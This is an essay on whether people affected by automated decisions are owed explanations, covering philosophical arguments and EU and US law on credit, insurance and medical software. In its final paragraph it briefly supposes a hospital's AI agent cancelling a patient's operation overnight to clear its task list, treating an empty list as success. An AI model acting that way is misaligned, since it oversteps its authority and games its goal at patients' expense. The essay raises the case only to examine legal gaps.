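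Suppose an insurer's model refuses a claim for sepsis treatment and gives the reason that the record shows no fever. The claimant finds a temperature of 39.4 °C in his notes and sends it in. If the insurer runs the model again, it may refuse the claim for another reason, and disproving the first will not have helped him. The insurer could instead promise to pay whenever a claimant disproves the stated reason. It would then have to pay even if the model would still refuse the claim, so the stated reason would affect the outcome whether or not it had caused the refusal.

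## Decisions about people: what is owed to the decision-subject

An insurer could avoid giving false reasons by refusing a claim without giving any. Most people would think it owes the claimant more than that. Philosophers disagree about why, and about whether what it owes is an explanation.

### The decision and its possible harm

Many lists of principles for AI require it to be "explicable", which roughly means that people can find out what a system based its output on. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that this requirement is misplaced, because the need for an explanation depends on a decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes the decision. He doesn't mind when his daughter suddenly starts to dance and can't say why, but he expects a reason when she hits her brother. The hitting calls for an explanation because it hurt someone, not because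 children in general must be explicable.

On this view, a bank that refuses someone a loan must be able to explain the refusal, whether a manager or a program made it. A bank that uses an opaque program to spot card fraud doesn't have to explain the program's alarms, because a false one only locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Robbins would also allow opaque programs to check emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and to pick out moles that need a biopsy.

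Some of these uses are riskier than he suggests. The mole program can classify a melanoma as harmless, in which case there is no biopsy, yet he says the consequence of its decision is simply a biopsy. The cardiac arrest program could also do harm if operators come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no arrest. He mentions this worry, which a colleague raised, in a footnote, but says that an arrest the program misses leaves the caller no worse off than without it.

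The fraud program supports his position better. Its alarms do little harm as long as customers can clear them by text message. If the bank started using the same program to close accounts after three alarms, an innocent customer might be unable to pay her rent, and she would need to know which payments had looked suspicious.

Robbins wants the explanation to go to the person who uses the system, who can then accept the output or overrule it. He argues that an applicant who is told her debts were too high for her income can't judge whether they were high enough to justify a refusal, but a loan officer can. He allows that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. The arguments for a right to explanation start from those purposes.

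### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins also doubts that explaining an opaque system's decisions is worth the trouble. He thinks that if a loan officer knows enough to reject an explanation that mentions the applicant's height, the bank could write the acceptable grounds into an ordinary program instead. If nobody knows which grounds are acceptable, the explanation can't justify the decision. Robbins compares this second case to a program that paints modern pictures and explains every brushstroke. He concludes that banks and other institutions should keep machine learning out of decisions that need explanations.

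Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people can know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give each. A law school might agree to look only at college grades and an admissions test, then use machine learning to find the combination that selects the most talented students. This example supports the use of machine learning well, but it does little to justify opaque models, since anyone can read a formula with two weights.

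The loan officer could still spot an unacceptable ground without a complete list of acceptable ones, as the pneumonia doctors did. But the dilemma is harder to escape when the list already exists. The law on a disability benefit states who qualifies, so an agency that uses an opaque model to decide claims can't say that nobody could state the conditions. At most, it could say that it needs the model to establish a fact, such as whether a claimant is too ill to work.

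### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) begins with Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without learning the charge. Her modern example is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

Such people lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This is a group of abilities: to represent one's interests to decision-makers, to adjust one's conduct to the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

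1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has authority over them and they cannot realistically avoid it.
2. Such institutions threaten this interest when people cannot find out how they reach decisions.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of providing them is one that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

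The first premise covers many private institutions as well as governments, because few people can do without a job or credit. It also covers offices that use no computers, so Vredenburgh isn't holding programs to a special standard.

The person affected by a decision receives a causal explanation of how the rules produce decisions and a normative explanation of the reasons for those rules. Vredenburgh also wants people to have free access to experts who would explain the system to them, which answers Robbins's worry about applicants who can't judge their own debts. If every decision were correct, there would be no mistakes to put right, but people would still want a say in the rules and a chance to meet their requirements. They would also have no way of knowing that every decision was correct.

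Premise 3 needs more defence, because an explanation may achieve little by itself. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil describes Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded teacher whom Washington dismissed in 2011. The model used to score her teaching compared her pupils' test results with a prediction based on their earlier results. Wysocki suspected that staff at other schools had inflated those earlier results, which would have made her teaching look worse. She understood enough to object, but officials replied that the evidence was inconclusive, and she did not get her job back. Besides an explanation, she needed someone with a duty to investigate. But if she hadn't known that earlier results mattered, she would have had nothing to ask them to investigate.

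### Planning a life and authorising power

Buijsman reports a related argument by Vaassen, who holds that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences. Spelled out, the premises are that people can do this only if they know roughly how their present conduct will affect later decisions about them, and that opaque systems keep them from knowing.

Here, too, the explanation goes to the person affected, but it has to come early. Suppose a woman changes jobs in spring and applies for a mortgage in autumn. The lender refuses because it counts the years an applicant has spent in her current job. The refusal is correct under the lender's rule, so she has nothing to contest. If she had known the rule, she would have applied before changing jobs. An explanation can therefore be owed even when the decision is correct, and a letter sent after the refusal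 comes too late to help her decide when to apply.

Seth Lazar argues that AI systems create new power relations and intensify old ones, and that power is legitimate only if the people who authorise it can determine that officials have the authority to use it and are using it properly. He thinks they cannot determine this without explanations, according to *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023). In a democracy, citizens authorise public power, so the explanation has to reach even citizens who never applied for anything. They need to know what the system is for, which rules it follows and who approved it.

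For Lazar, even perfect results would not be enough, just as good laws do not make a dictatorship democratic. But citizens could learn what they need from a published account of the system and a reliable inspectorate, so his argument could succeed without giving an individual loan applicant a right to know why she was refused.

### A refused loan

Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to planning because they tell people what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017, partly because a company can provide them without revealing how its system works.

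Suppose a lender approves a loan when

I/2 + 2y ≥ 30,

where I is the applicant's yearly income in thousands and y is the number of years in her current job. An applicant with an income of 40 and three years in her job scores 20 + 6 = 26. The lender can truthfully say that she would have got the loan if she earned 48 (24 + 6 = 30). It can also truthfully say that she would have got it with two more years in her job (20 + 10 = 30), or with an income of 44 and one more year.

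The lender chooses which of these to tell her. "Earn 48" might lead her to take on extra work, while "stay two more years" might make her turn down a better job. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that whoever selects the counterfactual gains power over the person who acts on it, because that person can't see what else would have worked or why this one was chosen. Pamuk is writing about governments, but the same is true of a lender when someone badly needs the loan.

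A lender required to name the smallest change can still choose which change to name, because the answer depends on how it measures size. An increase from three years to five is smaller than an increase from 40 to 48 in absolute terms (two against eight), but larger in percentage terms (67 per cent against 20 per cent).

The choice also affects whether the applicant can find a mistake. Suppose she has been in her job for five years, but the lender copied her start date wrongly. Being told "Stay two more years" would make her suspicious, but being told "Earn 48" would not, and she might spend a year pursuing a pay rise she never needed.

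Following the advice can even lower her score. If she finds a job elsewhere that pays 48, her years go back to zero and her score falls to 24. She would need an income of 60 in a new job. Earning 48 would be enough only if she stayed with her employer, which the lender didn't mention. Even if she stays for two years, the lender may have raised the threshold to 32 by then. A counterfactual explanation describes one past decision, so the lender is bound by it later only if it makes a separate promise.

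Publishing the formula would solve most of these problems. The applicant could work out every combination that succeeds. She could also see that each year in a job counts as much as 4,000 of income, and ask why. A lender with a large neural network has no formula like this to publish, but it could let applicants try different entries on a website and see whether the decision changes.

The lender might object that disclosing its rule would make the rule less accurate. Years in a job may predict repayment only because reliable people tend to keep their jobs, and the prediction would get worse if others stayed just to get loans. Pamuk expects the reverse, that people who comply with a system make it more accurate. Either could happen, because a higher income makes a loan easier to repay whatever the borrower's motive for earning it, but two more years in the same job may not.

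Pamuk imagines a case with higher stakes, in which a child-protection system tells parents what they must do to get back a child the state has removed, such as give up alcohol or move house. The parents could hardly refuse, even if they saw no connection between the change and the child's safety. Parents can argue with a social worker who makes such demands. Pamuk also objects that counterfactual explanations locate the problem in the person, who learns how to satisfy the system but not whether its demands are fair.

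### What institutions can supply

Taylor doubts that institutions can supply what the arguments for a right to explanation demand. She assumes that one can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it. If a lender says that it refused a mortgage because of a short loan history, the applicant knows what to work on. But the applicant may also want to know whether the refusal was fair, and for that she needs to know why loan history counts. It might show that someone borrows responsibly, or it might simply go with being well off.

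Taylor sees three obstacles. First, it may be impossible to extract the factors that made a difference from a complex system. Second, asking the system for its reasons may make no sense, just as it makes no sense to ask a cloud for its reasons for raining. Third, even if institutions could meet these demands, they would have to be far more open than anyone ever required bank managers to be. Taylor thinks a right that demands this much openness needs a very strong case, though she does not treat the demand as an objection by itself.

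For loans, her first obstacle is smaller than it looks, because a lender can change an applicant's details and run the model again. Finding a useful change is harder, since a model with hundreds of inputs may reverse its answer only when many of them change together. The second obstacle mostly disappears if the applicant asks the lender, because people decided to predict defaults from loan histories and presumably had a reason. Taylor replies that companies usually keep such reasons secret. Unlike the unreadability of a neural network, though, that secrecy is something a legislature can end.

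Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without finding out why. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which starts from what women face rather than what misogynists think. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well this approach would protect people's ability to run their own lives. It would probably protect it badly, because the woman who changed jobs could not learn from approval rates for different groups that she should have applied in spring.

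Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified. But they argue that such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

How much the rarity of mistakes matters depends on what explanations cost. Suppose a lender explains every refusal at $2 each, and applicants notice every mistake that an explanation reveals. If one refusal in 100 contains a mistake that nothing else would reveal, the lender spends $200 for each mistake it corrects. If only one in 10,000 does, it spends $20,000. The lender with the two-part formula would pay almost nothing for its explanations. A lender that had to give up a more accurate model might pay much more than $2, and some of its customers would pay too.

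A right can also be worth having when few people need it. Most people under arrest probably have some idea why, but everyone may demand to hear the charge, because nobody can tell in advance who will need to hear it. Besides catching mistakes, explanations can tell refused applicants what to do differently. Almost all of them would like to know this, so the need that Vaassen describes is common. Karlan and Kugelberg would have to show that something else could meet it, such as published guidance on who usually gets a loan.

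Critics also object that supporters of the right to explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. Vredenburgh's version largely avoids this objection because it applies to any institution with enough power over people's lives.

### Consideration instead of explanation

A loan applicant might care more about whether anyone thought properly about her case than about what the lender tells her. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, some epistemic and some practical. A loan officer, for example, would have to assess the evidence about an applicant properly and take her interests seriously. Grant and colleagues think that decision-makers who use automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and that this counts heavily against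 using opaque systems.

Correct outcomes are not enough to meet such a duty. An officer who tossed a coin for each application and was right every time would not have considered any of the applicants. An officer who relies on an accurate network does not so clearly fail in the same way, because if the network predicts defaults better than she does, ignoring it would be a poor way to assess the evidence. She is more likely to fail on the practical side. Suppose an applicant encloses a letter saying that she missed two payments because her husband was dying. An officer who passes on the network's refusal may not know whether the letter affected the score, or whether anyone has decided how much it should count.

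Explanations are still necessary when a case has been considered. An officer could think about a case for an hour and then send a bare refusal, and the applicant couldn't tell it from one that took a second. At Cigna, company doctors officially decided every claim, and patients had no way to see that the doctors had not opened the files. An explanation of why the letter wasn't enough would be some evidence that someone had read it.

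### Public scrutiny

Pamuk wants officials to justify a decision system as a whole to the public. They would explain what they set it up to achieve, how they trained it, which errors they chose to tolerate, and who gains and loses from it. Citizens could then challenge these choices according to their own political standards. Unlike Vredenburgh, Pamuk does not make such an explanation a right of the individual applicant.

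Pamuk's first case is a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025, under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups. The government could then revoke their visas. A counterfactual explanation might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases. Other students would learn what not to write, and the government's power over their speech would grow. Pamuk thinks the public should instead ask how officials defined support for terrorism, whether the system affects some nationalities more than others, and how many wrongly revoked visas officials would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

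Publishing technical details is not enough for the person affected by a decision, because few people can interpret them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score the risk to children reported to its child welfare service. The county released much of its data, described its methods and paid for outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the software is biased against Black or poor families. According to Pamuk, officials never defended their goals and compromises in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

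Pamuk's best case for public scrutiny involves a formula rather than a machine-learning system. When Covid-19 led the British government to cancel school exams in 2020, the exams regulator calculated A-level grades from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 per cent of pupils got lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost most. Pamuk says the government's account of its aims, which included preventing grade inflation, showed the public who was responsible for what. Protests followed, and two senior officials lost their posts.

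Taylor could use the same case to argue for outcomes, because pupils could see that their grades had fallen without an explanation of the formula. The explanation mattered more for deciding whom to blame and what to change. The pupils could also protest together because so many of them suffered the same harm on the same day, whereas a claimant whose hospital sent the insurer the wrong file has no such group to join. Buijsman similarly argues that published information on a system's goals and performance helps people challenge the system but can fail to reveal a mistake in an individual case.

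### Explained but indefensible, defensible but unexplained

The A-level formula also shows the limits of a good explanation. Suppose no pupil at a school had got better than a B in chemistry for three years, and the formula gave this year's best pupil a B. The regulator could explain her grade completely by saying that her teachers ranked her first and that first place at her school was worth a B. She could understand and verify every step. But she could have changed the result only by going to another school, and she could reasonably think the grade was indefensible because it depended on other people's work.

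Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, which matters more than any right to an explanation. They imagine Tom, who is low on the waiting list for a kidney and wants to know why. LIME could construct a simple formula that would also put him there, but Babic and colleagues do not think this gives him a morally relevant reason. They want whoever is responsible for the list to defend it, for instance by the chance that each transplant will succeed and the years of life it is likely to add, and to keep race out of the ranking. A list that put fifty white patients in their fifties and in poor health above fifty healthier Black patients in their twenties would be hard to defend, however well someone explained it.

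Other decisions are defensible even though nobody can explain the individual result. Babic and colleagues think an agency with too little vaccine in an emergency might justifiably distribute it at random. Someone who loses the draw can ask why the agency held it and whether it was run honestly, but there is no reason why his neighbour won instead of him.

A decision can also be right even though the reason for it was bad. Robbins describes a chess player who chooses a move because it leaves the board looking balanced, and it happens to be the best move available. Nobody should take his advice on the next move. When an institution makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, people have an interest in its real reasons even if they can't fault the result, because bad reasons could lead to wrong decisions later.

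Babic and colleagues give those real grounds less importance. They compare justification to an appeal, in which a higher court reviews the first judge's stated reasons and doesn't ask what actually led her to the decision unless there is evidence that she took a bribe. People subject to automated decisions rarely have such evidence, because each of them sees only one decision. Suppose the lender quietly approves half of the applicants who score 26. It can still justify every refusal by pointing out that 26 is less than 30. An applicant who accepts this will not learn what distinguished her from the people with the same score who got loans, even if it was her surname.

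## Legal duties to explain, by the role a system plays

That applicant has a legal right to some explanation in both the European Union and the United States, but the explanation required differs between them. Other rules cover a hospital that buys a sepsis model and a doctor who reads its alerts, and these call for other kinds of explanation. Most of these rules make sense when sorted by the role the system plays, although legislators did not have such roles in mind.

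### Instructions and liability for products

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. These include many AI medical devices and the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 13, a company that supplies such a system must give clear instructions to the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and the measure used, what could make it dangerous, and what input data it needs. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people.

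Most of this is a use plan plus an institutional explanation. For example, a company selling a sepsis model like Epic's would presumably have to warn hospitals that early scores need a blood count. Deployers must also be able to interpret the output, but the company must describe features that help explain it only "where applicable". A company with an opaque network could supply thorough test results, state that the network offers no explanations, and argue that it has complied.

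These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did so mainly because technical standards were late.

Liability law gives manufacturers another motive to keep explanations. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

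Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient low scores all night, her treatment starts too late, and she loses a foot. Without special rules, she might have to prove what was wrong inside the model. Under the directive, once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective, which Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes as a powerful incentive to cooperate. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

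If a model's instructions state that it misses 40 per cent of cases, one missed case is weak evidence of a fault. But suppose the instructions state that it misses only 5 per cent, and the court thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a fault has raised this to 40 per cent. The model was eight times as likely to miss her case with the fault as without it, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of two in three. She can make this argument without anyone explaining how the network works.

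The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and will find this easier if it understands its own model. An opaque system therefore puts the manufacturer at a disadvantage under the directive, whereas under the English presumption about computers it disadvantages the accused. However, the directive only covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a false shortfall in a branch's accounts.

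### Advice that a professional can review

American law has a rule for software that advises doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines;
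- it supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her;
- it lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its developer may have to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. A developer who can't give doctors reasons they can weigh can still sell this kind of software if it passes official scrutiny of its performance.

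The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind that method and the results of clinical studies. The software should also give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing.

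A neural network could meet these recommendations. The guidance names "AI/ML techniques" as a method that developers might summarise, although *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects that the FDA does not address. The guidance also describes a trained model that fails the fourth criterion. The model reads a patient's record after a routine mammogram and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time. It fails because the doctor can't find out exactly which information it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

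A developer can fix the first two problems with better documents. Fixing the third takes something like LIME's list of influential factors, which can be wrong. The FDA gives no method for checking whether the listed variables influenced the output. A developer could therefore appear to meet the criterion with an inaccurate list, even though the doctor would not be reviewing the real basis of the recommendation.

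The FDA counts sepsis alerts as devices however well the developer explains them, partly because they support urgent decisions and a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says gets worse under time pressure. For the same reason, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply in full if the software predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. Covington points out that the agency has still not defined "time critical".

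This fits the evidence on reliance, since explanations mainly helped people who could check them. It also means the law treats an urgent advisor more like a product. In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI system for sepsis, as a medical device.

### Automated decisions under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, unless the person consents, a contract makes them necessary or a law allows them. If the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can contest it, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

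Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, and it was unclear whether that company made a decision. The EU Court of Justice considered this question in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

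The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also worried that counting only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank about the logic behind the score, and the bank did not know that logic.

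*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled more of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

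The Court therefore rejected a bare mechanistic explanation and came close to endorsing counterfactual ones, though it did not say which of the many possible changes a company should mention. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation, so a plausible reason that a language model wrote afterwards would not be enough unless someone had checked that it matched.

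Readable models make this duty easier to meet. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria, with points that consumers can add up themselves.

### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision that significantly affects someone on the output of a high-risk system, and it covers most of the systems listed in Annex III. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer owes this explanation, while the supplier only has to provide the information for it through the Article 13 instructions. Unlike the GDPR rules, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also covers decisions by a loan officer who weighs a system's score with other evidence.

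It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it already applies. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

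Article 86 probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, the postponed date for Annex III systems. Someone refused a loan now could argue that it already applies because it refers to the Annex III list itself, which already exists, but the bank has a better argument. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. No Annex III system can meet that condition before then. Even afterwards, a bank could keep using an unchanged scoring model without owing this explanation. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

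### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just tell her that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and more than four are unlikely to help her. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of employment" without adding that hers was too short.

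The commentary offers two ways to select the principal reasons for a scored refusal. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The refused loan applicant described earlier had 20 points for income and 6 for years in her job, 4 short of the 30 she needed. Using invented averages, the two comparisons look like this:

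| | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 20 | 6 |
| Average for those who only just passed | 18 | 12 |
| Average for all applicants | 26 | 9 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls short only on years in her job. Compared with all applicants, she is 6 points short on income and 3 on years, so the notice lists income first. Both methods are lawful, but she might change jobs if the notice lists income first and stay if it lists only years.

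In a neural network, a factor has no fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the other inputs. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned that lenders who use a separate explanation method to approximate the reasons afterwards must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on a sample form if the true reason is not listed.

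Such circulars don't have the force of law, and the Bureau can withdraw guidance quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025. But the Act and Regulation B themselves require lenders to give specific reasons, so the duty remains even if the circulars are withdrawn. A lender that can't tell why its network rejected an applicant still risks breaking the law.

### One credit score in three roles

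Suppose a scoring company owns the formula and sells the applicant's score of 26 to a bank. The explanation the law requires depends on how the bank uses the score and where the applicant lives.

| Role of the score | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Does the duty apply yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product the bank buys (EU) | Scoring company to bank | Purpose, accuracy, limits and inputs | From December 2027 |
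| Advice to a loan officer (EU) | Scoring company and bank to officer | Enough to interpret the score and overrule it | From December 2027 |
| Decision (EU) | Scoring company or bank to applicant | The logic actually applied to her data | Yes |
| Decision (US) | Bank to applicant | The principal reasons for refusal | Yes |

The second row comes from the AI Act's rules on human oversight, which also require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be made aware of automation bias. For credit, these rules are the nearest European equivalent of the American test for medical advice. But a medical developer can avoid device regulation by meeting the American test, while a lender that meets the oversight rules is still bound by the other duties.

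If the score is a product, the bank might learn that nine in ten people who scored above 30 repaid their loans. The applicant can do little with this figure, and product liability won't help her either, because being refused a loan is a purely financial loss. If the score decides whether she gets the loan, she might be told in Germany that two more years in her job would have raised her score to 30, while in Ohio the only reason given might be "length of employment".

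The two legal systems also differ on who made the decision. Under *SCHUFA Holding*, the scoring company may itself have made a decision and so owe the explanation. An American lender that refuses someone credit because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied the report, and that the agency did not make the decision and can't give her the reasons for it.

Neither the American notice nor the European explanation has to justify the formula. The applicant can learn that time in a job counts without learning why one year is worth 4,000 of income. In Babic and colleagues' terms, she has a right to an explanation but not to a justification, although discrimination law may force a lender to justify some factors.

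### When a person signs

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, a company can't avoid it by having an employee simply approve whatever the system decides. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in them was little more than symbolic.

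After *SCHUFA Holding*, a bank employee's signature on a refusal matters less, because the credit score itself can be the decision. But the bank can still deny that it drew strongly on the score. On the day of the judgment, SCHUFA said most of its clients had told it that the score was important but not usually decisive by itself.

A bank could test how much the score influences its officers by giving them the same files with different scores. If they refused 95 per cent of applicants shown with a low score and 15 per cent of the same applicants shown with a high one, the score would be determining most of their decisions. Refusal rates of 60 and 55 per cent would mean that the officers were mostly deciding for themselves. This is a better test than counting how often officers agree with the score, since a careful officer may reach the same conclusion independently. Regulators could require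 banks to run such tests, which resemble those in which researchers plant hints to find out what changed a language model's answer.

The American test for medical software is easier to satisfy on paper, because it depends on the software's intended use. A developer can meet the fourth criterion by supplying the right information for a doctor to review, even if many doctors click "accept" without reading it. In January 2026 the FDA also said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples recommends a specific antibiotic "for an HCP to consider" (a health care professional). A doctor shown only one option may review it as briefly as Cigna's doctors reviewed their claims.

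Health insurance rules have the same weakness. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so AI cannot make that decision by itself. Such a law protects patients only if someone checks how the professionals decide.

American credit law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing an application, even when an officer signs the decision. If the lender refuses the application because of its score, the reasons must come from the score. If the application passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must be the ones the officer considered.

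### Where the roles and the law come apart

Two systems with the same role can come under different rules because they are used in different industries. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance, but not a private insurer's decisions on claims. Someone who is quoted a high premium by a model may therefore eventually have a right to an explanation under Article 86, but the claimant whose sepsis bill is refused by a model will not. He would have to rely on the GDPR and show that the refusal was solely automated. A claimant in a public scheme may be better off, because Annex III includes decisions on public benefits and healthcare.

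There is little law specifically about agents. The European Union's Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but the codes create no duty to explain what an agent was trying to do. If a hospital's agent cancelled a patient's operation overnight to clear its task list, the patient could use the GDPR to ask about the logic of that decision. The GDPR would not help the hospital find out from the developer why the agent treated an empty list as success, so the hospital would need to have secured a right to that explanation in its contract.
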